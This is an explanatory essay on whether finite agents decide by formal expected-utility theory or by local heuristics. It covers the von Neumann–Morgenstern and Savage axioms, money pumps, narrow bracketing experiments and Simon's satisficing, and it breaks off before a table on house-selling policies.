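# Do finite agents decide by local heuristics or by formal decision theory?

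## Formal decision theories, finite agents and the argument from cost

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, or ought to choose, among options whose results they cannot foresee with certainty. The agent is usually a person, but economists also apply the theory to firms, biologists to animals and engineers to machines. Most of the subject has developed around one rule, maximizing expected utility, which theorists worked out for an agent with consistent preferences and unlimited time, memory and computing power. No such agent exists, and any animal, person or computer has to stop deliberating at some point and act. Deliberation also takes time and energy that could go to something else. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have long debated whether finite agents decide by anything like the formal rule or case by case with simple shortcuts, and whether using shortcuts is a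 failing.

### Expected utility and its axioms

The expected utility of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Suppose she values a dry walk with free hands at 10, a dry walk carrying an umbrella at 8 and a soaking at 0, and thinks the chance of rain is 30 per cent.

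| | No rain (0.7) | Rain (0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella | 10 | 0 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 |
| Take the umbrella | 8 | 8 | 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 8 = 8 |

She takes the umbrella. If she put the chance of rain below 20 per cent, the calculation would favour leaving it at home.

For this to work, the utilities must contain more information than a ranking. A coin toss between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, and a toss between outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. But if the numbers record only the order of the outcomes, a theorist could replace the 5 with 10, raising the second average to 5 and reversing the comparison. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used lotteries to solve this problem. If someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, we can ask her what chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam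 as the other prize, would be exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. If she answers three quarters, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms exactly when there is a utility function whose expected value ranks lotteries as she ranks them. Completeness requires that she can compare any two lotteries, preferring one or being indifferent. Transitivity requires that if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she also likes C at least as much as A. Continuity requires that when B lies between A and C in her ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. This rules out an outcome so terrible that no chance of it, however tiny, is worth taking. People accept a tiny chance of death when they cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, though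 many balk at the axiom when the outcome is death. Independence requires her to ignore what two lotteries have in common, so if she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, she must also prefer a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam to a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam.

The theorem is about the pattern of her preferences. It allows a theorist to represent her as maximizing expected utility, whether or not she has ever calculated an expected utility.

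Most decisions do not come with known probabilities, as lotteries do. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for the summit may have weather statistics for the region, but she still has to judge how far they apply to today. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage derived the probabilities from the agent's preferences. In his theory, an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. If someone would rather win a prize on heads than on tails, and cares about the prize and not about the coin, she evidently thinks heads more likely. Savage required, among other things, that such comparisons stay the same when the prize changes. He proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy his axioms, a single probability function captures her beliefs, a utility function captures her desires, and she ranks acts by their expected utility.

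Savage's agent needs a very large set of preferences, because it has to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including acts that nobody could perform, such as getting soaked whatever the weather. The umbrella problem, with two states and three outcomes, has nine such assignments. A problem with ten states and ten outcomes has ten billion.

Results of this type are called representation theorems. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* ranks them as the most compelling arguments for maximizing expected utility, because they derive the full rule from modest constraints on preference. As these theorems illustrate, a formal decision theory in the sense used here is a general rule, defended by axioms or proofs, that ranks the options in every decision problem of a stated kind.

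### Describing, guiding and evaluating

The philosopher Lara Buchak (2009), in a review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*, distinguishes three uses of such a rule. Scientists use decision theory to predict and explain what agents do, agents use it to work out what to do, and critics use it to judge whether an agent chose well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* makes a similar division and illustrates it with arithmetic. Peano's axioms define correct addition, and anyone marking a sum relies on them at least tacitly. But they are useless for teaching a six-year-old to add, and they do not describe how she thinks when she adds. A good curriculum depends on facts about children as well as on the axioms.

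The claim that heuristics are the best model of finite agents therefore means different things depending on whether it is used as a description, as advice or as a standard for judging choices. As a description, it means that heuristics predict choices better than utility calculations do or, more ambitiously, that they match the steps the agent carries out. A model can predict choices without matching those steps. Milton Friedman and Savage compared economic agents to an expert billiards player, who plays as if he had mastered the laws of physics. A model that assumes he has mastered them can predict his shots well and still be wrong about his thoughts. As advice, the claim means that an agent would do better to follow heuristics than to attempt the calculation. The claim is much harder to defend as a standard for judging whether a choice was good, because a rule of thumb sometimes fails badly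 in a case it does not suit, and anyone who calls that a failure is already judging the rule by some other standard.

Bermúdez maintains that no single version of decision theory can do all three jobs. One of his examples is Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's experiment about a disease that threatens 600 people. Most people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, but most prefer the gamble when the same options are described as 400 certain deaths or a one-in-three chance of none. A theory that evaluates choices should treat the two descriptions as the same outcome, but one that predicts choices has to distinguish them. Bermúdez also argues, in *Pitfalls for realistic decision theory*, that making the theory more realistic for one purpose may make it worse for another. His example is resolute choice, in which an agent sticks to an earlier plan.

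Buchak finds most of this convincing, but she disagrees with Bermúdez's further conclusion that a theory which cannot do all three jobs cannot do any of them. She thinks a theory may well be able to assess choices even if it is little use to the person making them, because the assessor can consider things the agent could not have known or thought about. If she is right, showing that nobody can calculate expected utilities does little to undermine expected utility as a standard for assessing choices.

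### The argument from cost

All physical agents have limits, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* collects some of the human ones: short-term memory holds around seven items, perhaps only four, and people can track four or five moving objects at once. Consistency, the least that formal theory asks of an agent, already overtaxes such a creature. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak pointed out that someone with just 140 independent beliefs could never check them all for consistency. The beliefs can be true or false in 2 to the power of 140 combinations, a number with 43 digits, and a very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to go through them. (The encyclopedia calls these combinations pairs, which is a slip: 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs.)

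Savage saw the difficulty in his own theory. To comply with his axioms, a person betting on a remote digit of π has to compute that digit, even if the computing costs more than the prize. He suspected that including the cost of thinking in the theory would lead to paradox, but said he could not prove it.

The deliberation cost of a decision is the time and energy it takes to reach, together with the opportunities missed in the meantime. A heuristic is a procedure that keeps this cost low by ignoring some of the available information or options. For example, "Take the umbrella if the sky is grey" ignores the forecast and the length of the walk. An agent decides locally when she considers only a few features of the case at hand and doesn't work out how the decision will affect her other choices. Someone decides locally, for instance, if she buys the cheapest refrigerator in the shop without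 considering how the electricity bills will limit what she can buy later.

Critics often call such rules ad hoc, meaning that each fits one kind of case and has no general proof behind it. That description is fair, but an agent may still have good reason to use a patchwork of rules. The complaint is more serious against a scientist who invents a new rule to explain each new observation, because that explains nothing. *Why Bounded Rationality?*, by the economist John Conlisk (1996), answers this complaint by proposing that departures from perfect rationality should vary systematically with the time and effort that deliberation takes. A scientist could then explain an agent's ad hoc rules without inventing a new rule for each observation.

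With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Calculating the best option exactly is costly, and often very costly.
2. The exact answer often gains little over the answer a simple rule gives.
3. Natural selection, learning and deliberate design favour procedures with the higher net payoff, that is, payoff minus deliberation cost.
4. So finite agents decide by local rules.
5. So formal decision theory does not describe finite agents, and perhaps should not guide them either.

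The argument from cost dates back to at least 1921, when the economist Frank Knight wrote that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" where deliberation takes more effort than it is worth. Each step of the argument needs some qualification.

The claim about small gains relies on the fact that a smooth curve is almost flat near its peak, so small mistakes lose little. Suppose a firm earns 100 − (x − 10)² from making x units. The best output is 10. Making 11 units, an error of 10 per cent, loses 1 per cent of the payoff, making 12 loses 4 per cent, and making 15 loses a quarter. The economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen called agents near the top of such a curve "near rational". Conlisk sets their result beside work on computational complexity, which suggests that finding the exact peak may take an "astronomical" amount of computation. The flatness helps only where payoffs vary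 smoothly and the rule lands near the best choice. It doesn't help the walker with her umbrella, because she has only two options and neither is close to the other.

Selection is less reliable than the argument requires. Conlisk accepts that competition may favour a low-effort rule over optimization that takes more effort, but models of competing firms give mixed results, and consumers who shop wastefully survive, only slightly worse off. Learning works well when an agent faces the same simple problem many times and gets quick feedback, but it does little for a young person planning a career and retirement, who gets one attempt. Stevens (2008) describes natural selection as optimizing behaviour within the limits of trade-offs and the building blocks a species already has. This account allows for low-effort rules but does not show that selection favoured them. *Gigerenzer's Evolutionary Arguments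 against Rational Choice Theory (2011)* goes further, objecting that the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues, who argue from natural selection to simple heuristics, rely on facts about the human past that nobody has.

An agent could also save computation without always using local rules. It could calculate when a lot is at stake and use a rule the rest of the time, with arithmetic determining how often it should calculate.

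### When the rule wins

Let the exact method yield a payoff V at a deliberation cost C, and let the rule yield v at a cost c, all on one scale. The rule does better when v − c is greater than V − C. Rearranged, the condition is

V − v < C − c.

The rule is better when the payoff it gives up is smaller than the deliberation cost it saves. Suppose the exact method earns 100 and costs 8, for a net 92, while the rule earns 95 and costs 1, for a net 94. The rule gives up 5 and saves 7, so it is better. If the payoffs are ten times larger and the costs stay the same, the exact method nets 1,000 − 8 = 992 and the rule nets 950 − 1 = 949. The rule still saves 7, but it now gives up 50. With these figures, the exact method becomes better once the payoffs grow by more than 40 per cent.

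The effort needed to calculate usually rises with the stakes. Choosing a career matters more than choosing lunch, but it is also far harder to think through, so high stakes alone are not enough reason to calculate.

Whether calculation beats the rule also depends on whether the decision recurs and the agent can remember her answer. If she must calculate afresh each time, she nets 92 on every occasion, against 94 for the rule. But suppose she can remember the answer, and reusing it subtracts 1 from her payoff. Over two occasions she nets 92 + 99 = 191, against 188 for the rule, and her lead grows by 5 each time after that. After the first occasion she no longer calculates but applies a stored answer, which from the outside looks just like following a rule of thumb. Observing that an agent follows a simple rule therefore does not establish that calculation played no part in producing it.

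The inequality is also relevant to step 5. It compares procedures by their payoffs, and when those payoffs are uncertain, the natural comparison is by expected value. An advocate of heuristics who argues this way rejects expected utility as a decision procedure but still uses something very like it to evaluate procedures.

There are three main positions on the argument. Defenders of formal theory hold that expected utility, or some other general rule based on axioms, sets the standard for every agent, and that shortcuts are justified as approximations to it. Defenders of local rules hold that finite agents do and should decide with heuristics suited to their surroundings, such as taking the first option that is good enough (satisficing), because exact calculation is appropriate only in what Savage called small worlds, where an agent can examine every possibility in advance. The third position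 holds that the right rules are those with the best results after accounting for the time and effort of thinking, which makes metareasoning, or reasoning about whether to go on reasoning, part of decision theory itself.

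## The case for formal decision theory: consistency and what breaking it costs

Defenders of formal decision theory can agree that nobody calculates expected utilities in a supermarket, because they are defending a standard for judging choices. The standard demands little of an agent, who may want whatever she likes and be as cautious or daring as she likes. If her preferences satisfy the axioms, the representation theorems show that she already chooses as if she were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. To reject expected utility, she has to say which axiom she is willing to break.

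Savage applied this test to himself. When the French economist Maurice Allais showed him that his answers to some questions about gambles broke his own axioms, Savage took the inconsistency as a sign of a mistake and changed the answers.

The axioms demand slightly more than consistency. Someone who can't say whether she would rather lose her sight or her hearing violates completeness, but she hasn't contradicted herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls completeness more a mathematical convenience than a principle of rationality, and theorists since Robert Aumann in 1962 have developed versions of expected utility without it. Transitivity is closer to what most people mean by consistency, and defenders have a well-known argument that violating it costs money.

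### The money pump

In *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, David Thorstad describes a sensible-looking rule for buying a car that leads to cyclic preferences. A buyer choosing among three cars compares them in pairs. She takes the cheaper car unless the two prices are within $1,000 of each other, in which case she takes the one with the clearly better safety rating.

| | Price | Safety rating |
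|---|---|---|
| Car A | $19,000 | 4 stars |
| Car B | $18,600 | 2.5 stars |
| Car C | $17,800 | 1 star |

She chooses A over B because A is safer and the $400 difference is too small to count. She chooses B over C because B is safer and the $800 difference is also too small to count. The difference between A and C is $1,200, which does count, so she chooses C. She therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

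Now suppose she owns car C, and a dealer offers to exchange any car for any other at the difference in price plus a $100 fee.

| Exchange | What it costs her | Why she accepts |
|---|---|---|
| C for B | $800 + $100 = $900 | Less than $1,000, and B is safer |
| B for A | $400 + $100 = $500 | Less than $1,000, and A is safer |
| A for C | She gets back $1,200 − $100 = $1,100 | More than $1,000, so she takes the cheaper car |

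She owns car C again, but she has paid $1,400 and got back $1,100, so she is $300 poorer. If she keeps following the rule, she will repeat the trades, and ten rounds will cost her $3,000. Philosophers call such an agent a money pump. She preferred each exchange to keeping the car she had, so defenders of the axioms blame her preferences for the loss.

The pump works only if the dealer knows the buyer's preferences, those preferences stay the same throughout, and the buyer accepts every exchange without thinking about the ones before or after. A buyer who remembered starting with car C would probably refuse to repeat the exchanges. But she would then be considering how her choices add up, which an agent who decides locally does not do.

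It is also unclear how many people have cyclic preferences. Psychologists have reported violations of transitivity since the 1950s, but according to the encyclopedia, the experiments often compare choices made at different times. Someone who chooses A over B on Monday and B over A on Friday may have changed her mind. The axioms apply to preferences at a single moment. Michel Regenwetter and colleagues argued in 2011 that the evidence for cycles at a single moment is weak.

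### Two gambles on one page

A different demonstration needs neither cyclic preferences nor a dealer. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman gave people two decisions to make together. The first was between

- A: a sure gain of $240, and
- B: a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000, and otherwise nothing.

The second was between

- C: a sure loss of $750, and
- D: a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000, and otherwise nothing.

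Most people choose A and D. Rabin and Weizsäcker's *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (2009) reports that 73 per cent of Tversky and Kahneman's participants did so when the stakes were large but imaginary, and 60 per cent when they were small but real. The problem with this pair becomes clear when the outcomes of A and D are combined.

| | 25 per cent chance | 75 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
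| A and D | 240 + 0 = $240 gain | 240 − 1,000 = $760 loss |
| B and C | 1,000 − 750 = $250 gain | 0 − 750 = $750 loss |

The chances are the same for both pairs, but B and C together give $10 more in the good case and lose $10 less in the bad one. Economists say that B and C dominate A and D. This compares the chances each pair offers. B and D are separate draws, so B and C could still turn out worse on a particular occasion. Anyone who prefers more money to less should choose B and C, whatever her attitude to risk.

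Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, which describes how people choose among risks, explains the mistake. People tend to play safe with gains and gamble to avoid losses. Either tendency may be reasonable alone, but applying each to its own decision leads people to choose A and D. Economists call this kind of local decision-making narrow bracketing, which means evaluating each decision separately when the outcomes will be added together.

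### The theorem on narrow bracketing

The economists Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker proved that the problem extends far beyond these gambles. Their theorem relies on the risk premium, which is how much of a gamble's average value a person would give up to avoid the risk. If someone values a coin toss between $0 and $100 at $40, her risk premium is $10, because the toss pays $50 on average.

Suppose she is less worried about the same risk when the amounts are higher, so that a toss between $1,000 and $1,100 is worth $1,048 to her. Her premium there is only $2. We can now offer her two decisions:

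1. $41 for certain, or a toss between $0 and $100. She takes the $41, since the toss is worth $40 to her.
2. $1,047 for certain, or a toss between $1,000 and $1,100. She takes the toss, since it is worth $1,048 to her.

Her choices give her $1,041 or $1,141 with equal chances. The opposite choices would have given her $1,047 or $1,147, also with equal chances, so she gets $6 less for the same risk.

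The method works whenever adding the same amount to every outcome of a gamble changes a person's premium. Whoever sets the problem can offer her certainty where she overpays for it and the gamble where she doesn't. Her loss can come as close as we like to the difference between the two premiums, $8 here. Tversky and Kahneman's problem has the same structure, because B is D with $1,000 added to each outcome.

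A person who brackets narrowly will choose a dominated combination in some pair of independent two-way decisions unless her premium for a gamble stays the same no matter what fixed amount we add to all its outcomes. Economists call this condition constant absolute risk aversion. Among expected-utility maximizers, only those with exponential utility functions meet it, with linear utility, or risk neutrality, as the limiting case. Rabin and Weizsäcker also considered people who give some weight to the combined outcome and some to each decision separately. For any utility function outside the exponential family, even a tiny weight on the separate decisions produces a dominated choice in some pair.

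The person in the example may satisfy every von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom within each decision, but she still loses money because she applies her preferences to each decision separately. The theorem therefore counts as much against calculating expected utility one decision at a time as against rules of thumb. The defender of formal decision theory sees this as a reason to apply the theory to all of an agent's choices together.

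### The experiments

Rabin and Weizsäcker ran a laboratory experiment and a survey to find out how often people make dominated choices. In the laboratory, 190 people, mostly students at University College London, each faced one version of Tversky and Kahneman's problem. The experimenters told them a day ahead that they would receive £22 for coming, partly so that they would think of the money as theirs by the time they risked losing some of it. Some participants made two decisions on the same sheet. Others made a single choice among the four combinations, with the combined payoffs already worked out.

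In the survey, a representative sample of Americans made hypothetical choices with stakes of up to $2,500. They faced the original problem and three new ones built from coin tosses. The table shows the share who chose the dominated pair.

| Problem | Stakes | Average loss from the dominated pair | Two separate decisions | One combined decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, laboratory | Real | £0.10 | 28% | 0% |
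| Original, laboratory | Imaginary | £0.10 | 34% | not run |
| Original × 100, laboratory | Imaginary | £10 | 54% | not run |
| Original, survey | Imaginary | $10 | 66% | 6% |
| Coin tosses, one mixing gains and losses | Imaginary | $50 | 50% | 29% |
| Coin tosses with a large sure gain | Imaginary | $50 | 50% | not run |
| Coin tosses with less round numbers | Imaginary | $75 | 40% | 3% |

The right-hand column is the best evidence that narrow bracketing causes the mistake. When people are shown the combinations, almost nobody chooses the worse one, so it can't be what many of them want. The exception is one of the coin-toss problems, where 29 per cent still chose it, and Rabin and Weizsäcker admit they have no good explanation for this.

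They also estimated that 89 per cent of people bracket narrowly, using a model in which some people combine their decisions and the rest treat each one separately. The model assumes that everyone has the same preferences, which is surely false, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on that assumption. Even if preferences varied without limit, people who combined their decisions could account for at most a third of the choices in the two survey groups that allow the comparison. *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, which used spending decisions with overlapping budgets, also provides evidence against full combination, rejecting it for 85 to 100 per cent of subjects across three experiments. Some of those subjects may still combine their decisions partially.

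The results also bear on whether people bracket narrowly to save effort. Survey respondents who solved three mathematical problems correctly made slightly fewer dominated choices, but the difference was not statistically significant. If arithmetic were the obstacle, they should have done much better. Perhaps most people never notice that there is anything to add up. But noticing also takes attention, and the experiment didn't measure how much.

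Rabin and Weizsäcker calculated that someone with the preferences they estimated could lose about $183 in a single pair of choices, but only if somebody designed the pair for that purpose. They did not investigate how often such pairs arise naturally, so the figure doesn't show how much the mistake costs people in daily life. They do suggest that people bracket at least as narrowly outside the laboratory, because people rarely see two related decisions side by side there.

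### Predicting without describing

People don't calculate expected utility, so anyone who defends it as a description of their decisions, as well as a standard for judging them, has to explain how it can describe them without that calculation. Friedman used the example of a billiards player to argue that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, whether or not its assumptions are realistic.

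This defence has some force, because an economist predicting how a petrol tax will affect driving doesn't need to know how each driver decides. The defence also fits how economists came to understand utility in the twentieth century. According to the encyclopedia, Paul Samuelson's work on revealed preference shifted their attention from how people reason to what they choose. Herbert Simon, who introduced the term "bounded rationality", thought this shift was a mistake because it left out the thinking that limited agents have to do.

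Friedman's defence is compatible with agents deciding entirely by rules of thumb, because it treats utility calculations only as a way of predicting choices. An as-if model therefore cannot count as evidence that agents decide some other way. The model also doesn't tell an agent how to choose, just as telling a novice at billiards to play as if she knew physics doesn't teach her how to play.

The defence also depends on how well the theory predicts choices, and the paired gambles are a hard test of that. The most standard version of the theory applies expected utility to total earnings. When stakes are this small compared with a lifetime's income, it predicts that people will nearly always choose the higher average payoff. In one of the survey groups, only 2 per cent of respondents chose as it predicts.

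A utility function applied to each decision separately predicts choices better. Rabin and Weizsäcker's best model of this kind predicted 63 per cent of all choices correctly, against 49 per cent for their best model of people who combine decisions and 45 per cent for random guessing. An as-if theorist can therefore keep a utility function, but only one that people apply to each decision separately. That version can't also serve as the standard for good choices, because following it leads people to choose dominated pairs.

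### The search for real losses

If inconsistency leaves people worse off, researchers should be able to find people it has harmed. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig searched the literature for such people in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016) and found very few.

A literature search on money pumps found 107 articles, none of which showed a person repeatedly losing money through intransitive choices.

Next they looked at preference reversals. Suppose someone prefers lottery A to lottery B, but would sell A for $3 and B only for $5. A trader can sell her B for $5, swap it for A, and then buy A from her for $3. She ends up with no ticket and $2 less. Of 1,036 articles on such reversals, only four tested whether people actually lose money this way, and in all four the people who lost money soon improved. In one experiment, the share of choices showing a reversal began at 33 per cent, halved after three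 rounds of trading and fell below 5 per cent after nine. In another, all but 2 of 54 participants stopped showing reversals after three rounds. In a third, the number of reversals was already low and did not drop, but the average loss per reversal fell by 39 per cent.

Arkes and colleagues found little more evidence that other kinds of inconsistency harm people. Hundreds of studies show that people choose differently when the same options are described differently, but only a few studies of negotiation measured anything like harm, such as the effect on a student's course grade. They found 200 publications on whether adding an irrelevant option changes people's choices, but none demonstrated harm. They also asked about 1,000 researchers for examples. The replies named ten studies, and only one seemed worth a closer look. In it, people placed imaginary bets that broke the rules of probability.

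They caution that a lack of evidence that inconsistency causes losses doesn't show that it causes none. Most of the studies weren't designed to measure such losses. They also didn't search for narrow bracketing, so they missed the most direct evidence. In Rabin and Weizsäcker's laboratory experiment, 28 per cent of participants with real money at stake chose a pair of options that was worse by ten pence whatever their attitude to risk, which is a small but demonstrated loss.

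The experiments on preference reversals also help the defender more than Arkes and colleagues suggest. People learned to be more consistent because they first lost money to traders by being inconsistent. In most of life, nobody repeats the trade nine times and shows people what they lost, so someone who buys too much insurance on small items and too little on her house may never find out that she chose badly.

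Arkes and colleagues also argue that consistency has less to do with good judgement than theorists assume. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked people about screening for prostate cancer and compared the consistency and accuracy of their beliefs. Among 125 academics, nearly all of them economists, the correlation was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. People can therefore be consistently wrong, but few defenders of the axioms claim that consistency makes people well informed, and a single study of one medical test doesn't show whether consistency helps elsewhere.

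A study of more than 800 people by Nathan Berg, Catherine Eckel and Cathleen Johnson more directly challenges the view that inconsistency usually makes people poorer. Those whose choices violated expected utility and consistency over time earned more on average than those whose choices did not, even after the researchers allowed for attitudes to risk. However, the axioms don't require anyone to maximize earnings, so a consistent person could prefer to earn less and worry less.

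### When a cycle is the best policy

Arkes and colleagues go further and claim that breaking the axioms is sometimes the best thing to do. They cite a model by Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer of an animal feeding in winter. The animal uses one unit of energy in each period, can store up to 40, and dies if it runs out. It chooses between two of three feeding places:

- A gives two units half the time and has no predators.
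- B gives two units 55 per cent of the time, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of death from a predator.
- C gives two units 75 per cent of the time, with the same risk of predators as B.

When its reserves are between 15 and 38, the animal does best by choosing B over A, C over B, and A over C.

These choices make sense, even though they look like a cycle, if the animal will face the same pair of places again. When it can return to C, it can stay safe at A for now, because it can quickly refill its reserves at C if they run low. Refilling takes much longer at B, so when B is the only alternative to A, the animal has to start earlier.

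A defender of formal theory can reply that the options were not the same in each choice. Feeding at A with C available later is a different prospect from feeding at A with only B available. Once we describe the prospects fully, the cycle disappears and the animal is maximizing its chance of survival, which is the kind of calculation formal theory recommends. On this reading, the example shows that describing a choice too locally can make consistent behavior look inconsistent.

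However, if the reply lets a theorist redraw the options after every apparent violation, no behaviour can ever violate the axioms. The economist Amartya Sen imagined a polite dinner guest who takes an apple when there are two in the basket but leaves it when there is only one. We can make his choices consistent by treating "taking the last apple" as a different option from "taking an apple". Sen concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without knowing something about the chooser's aims or values. The axioms can still be useful to the guest, who knows why he left the apple, but they are much less useful to an observer who sees only what he took.

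### Trading consistency for accuracy

Thorstad asks whether limited agents should try to be as consistent as they can. His car buyer could avoid the money pump by dropping the $1,000 allowance and always buying the cheapest car. Her preferences would then be transitive, but she would buy a one-star car to save a few hundred dollars. Ignoring small price differences improves her choices but also makes the cycle possible.

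In Thorstad's second example, a shopper thinks carefully about which cereal to buy, chooses muesli, and keeps buying it out of habit. Meanwhile, the muesli boxes shrink and the price goes up. One week something prompts her to reconsider, and she switches to granola. Neither cereal has changed since the week before, so her choices in those two weeks are inconsistent. Another shopper uses a quick rule every week, always taking the cereal of better quality. She is consistent, but she goes on buying the overpriced muesli. Thorstad concludes that using several methods, and saving the careful ones for occasional use, often leads to better decisions and less consistency.

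A mathematical result seems to contradict him. Suppose someone thinks the chance of rain is 70 per cent and the chance of no rain is 50 per cent. These add up to more than 100 per cent, so her beliefs are inconsistent. The nearest consistent beliefs are 60 and 40 per cent. A common way of measuring inaccuracy is to add up the squared differences between each belief and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0.

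| | Inaccuracy if it rains | Inaccuracy if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs of 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 |
| Beliefs of 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

The consistent beliefs are more accurate whatever the weather turns out to be. The philosopher Julia Staffel has shown that, for a range of accuracy measures, moving inconsistent beliefs straight towards the nearest consistent ones always makes them more accurate.

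Thorstad accepts this result but points out that it compares finished sets of beliefs, without accounting for how someone would have to think to keep them consistent. If she had to rely on one crude method for everything, her beliefs might be consistent but less accurate overall. This objection applies the distinction between a standard of evaluation and a decision procedure to beliefs.

Thorstad shows that the trade-off can occur, and he claims only that it often does. His examples are invented, and he doesn't measure how much accuracy people gain by tolerating inconsistency. His car buyer also has a third option. She could value each safety star at $500 and subtract the total from each car's price. Car A then costs her the equivalent of $17,000, car C $17,300 and car B $17,350. This method uses both features, prevents cycles in her preferences and takes less than a minute. Thorstad replies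 that considering everything relevant is often not feasible. It is feasible with two features, so how often his trade-off matters depends on how complicated people's real decisions are.

### What it would cost to stop

A defender of formal decision theory can point to the real loss in the paired gambles, which doesn't depend on anyone's tastes. To show that people should change how they decide, the defender also has to show that avoiding this loss is worth the effort.

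Working out all four combinations may not have been worth the effort in the laboratory. Participants received about £22 for 40 to 50 minutes, or roughly 50 pence a minute. At that rate, ten pence pays for about 12 seconds, and few people could work out the combinations that fast. But saving effort doesn't explain the results with larger sums. When the experimenters multiplied the amounts by 100, the share choosing the dominated pair rose from 34 to 54 per cent. Those larger sums were imaginary, however, so nobody lost money by not thinking. Rabin and Weizsäcker did not run a version with large real losses, which would be the best test of whether people combine their decisions when the gain is worth the effort.

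Presenting the combinations together removed most of the mistakes, but the experimenters had done the combining. In ordinary life, the agent would have to work out which of her decisions belong together and then compare the combinations. Two yes-or-no decisions have four combinations, ten have 1,024 and twenty have more than a million, so nobody could combine all her decisions this way.

She may not need to. By Rabin and Weizsäcker's theorem, someone whose risk premium never changes can decide one gamble at a time without choosing a dominated pair. The simplest way is to ignore risk and take the option with the higher average payoff. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem, she would choose gamble B, worth $250 on average, over the sure $240. She could choose either C or D, since both lose $750 on average. This rule would be reckless if she were betting her house, but it is reasonable for small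 sums. It is also a local rule, although it took an analysis of combined choices to show why it works.

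## The case for local rules: satisficing, small worlds and partial plans

Many defenders of local rules argue that for most decisions no agent could work out how all its choices combine, so agents need rules that don't require them to. The best-known version of this argument comes from Herbert Simon, who asked in the 1950s how an agent could choose sensibly with the information and computing power that people and animals actually have.

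### Searching for something good enough

Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) begins with what the classical theory requires of an agent. She has to attach a definite payoff to every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes and, if she maximizes expected value, give each one a probability. Simon knew of no evidence that people perform these calculations in situations of any complexity. He allowed that the unconscious might be better at deciding than the conscious mind, but he thought it reasonable to look for a simpler process.

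Simon's alternative to maximizing utility divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones according to the agent's aspiration level, a term he took from psychology. The agent examines her options one at a time and chooses the first that meets that level. Simon called this satisficing in 1956.

Suppose a renter is looking for a flat in a city where any flat she turns down is gone by the evening. She wants to pay no more than £1,100 a month and travel no more than 30 minutes to work. If three flats in a row fail to meet these limits, she raises them by £50 and 5 minutes.

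| Viewing | Rent | Journey | Her limits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1,250 | 20 min | £1,100 and 30 min | Too expensive |
| 2 | £1,050 | 50 min | £1,100 and 30 min | Too far |
| 3 | £1,150 | 35 min | £1,100 and 30 min | Too expensive and too far |
| 4 | £1,200 | 25 min | £1,150 and 35 min | Too expensive |
| 5 | £1,125 | 35 min | £1,150 and 35 min | She takes it |

To optimize, she would need to know much more, including the probability that one flat will still be available if her offer on another fails, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions in its own flat-hunting example. It is hard to see how she could work that out. She would also need an exchange rate between money and travelling time. As a satisficer she does not need one, because she has a separate limit for each. She may be unable to say whether the first flat was better than the second, which would violate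 the completeness axiom, but this does not affect her search.

An objection to satisficing is that one satisfactory option may be much worse than another. Simon considered someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory, but any sensible seller prefers the second. Simon replied that the seller often has to accept or refuse the first offer before she knows whether the second will come, and for that decision she needs only an acceptance price.

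When the options are all available at once, the case for satisficing depends on how much searching it saves. Simon tried it on two positions from the middle of a chess game. Sixteen moves, eight by each player, can be played in about 10²⁴ legal ways. By looking for a move that led to a clearly won position, and then checking the opponent's possible replies, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines. A player who finds a forced checkmate this way has no reason to look for another one. In most positions, though, a good move may be worse than the best move, and Simon's rough trial didn't measure how much strength a player gives up.

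### Setting the aspiration level

The result of the renter's search depended mostly on her limits, which she had to set somehow. With low standards she would have taken the first flat she saw, and with very high ones she would still be looking. Critics therefore argue that choosing the right standards may be as hard as finding the best option. In the encyclopedia's example, a car buyer has to decide which features a good enough car should have, how desirable each one is and how sure she must be of getting it.

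Simon showed in an appendix what the exact answer involves for the house seller. On any day, she should accept an offer only if it beats the average price she could expect by waiting and choosing well from then on. Suppose she gets one offer a day, equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and has to sell by the third day. On day three she has to take whatever she is offered, which averages $15,000, so on day two she should accept anything above $15,000. Half of all offers are above that, and those average $17,500. If she reaches day two, she can therefore expect an average of $16,250 (half of $17,500 plus half of $15,000), so on day one she should accept only an offer above $16,250.

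The next table compares this policy with some cruder ones. In each case she takes any offer on day three.

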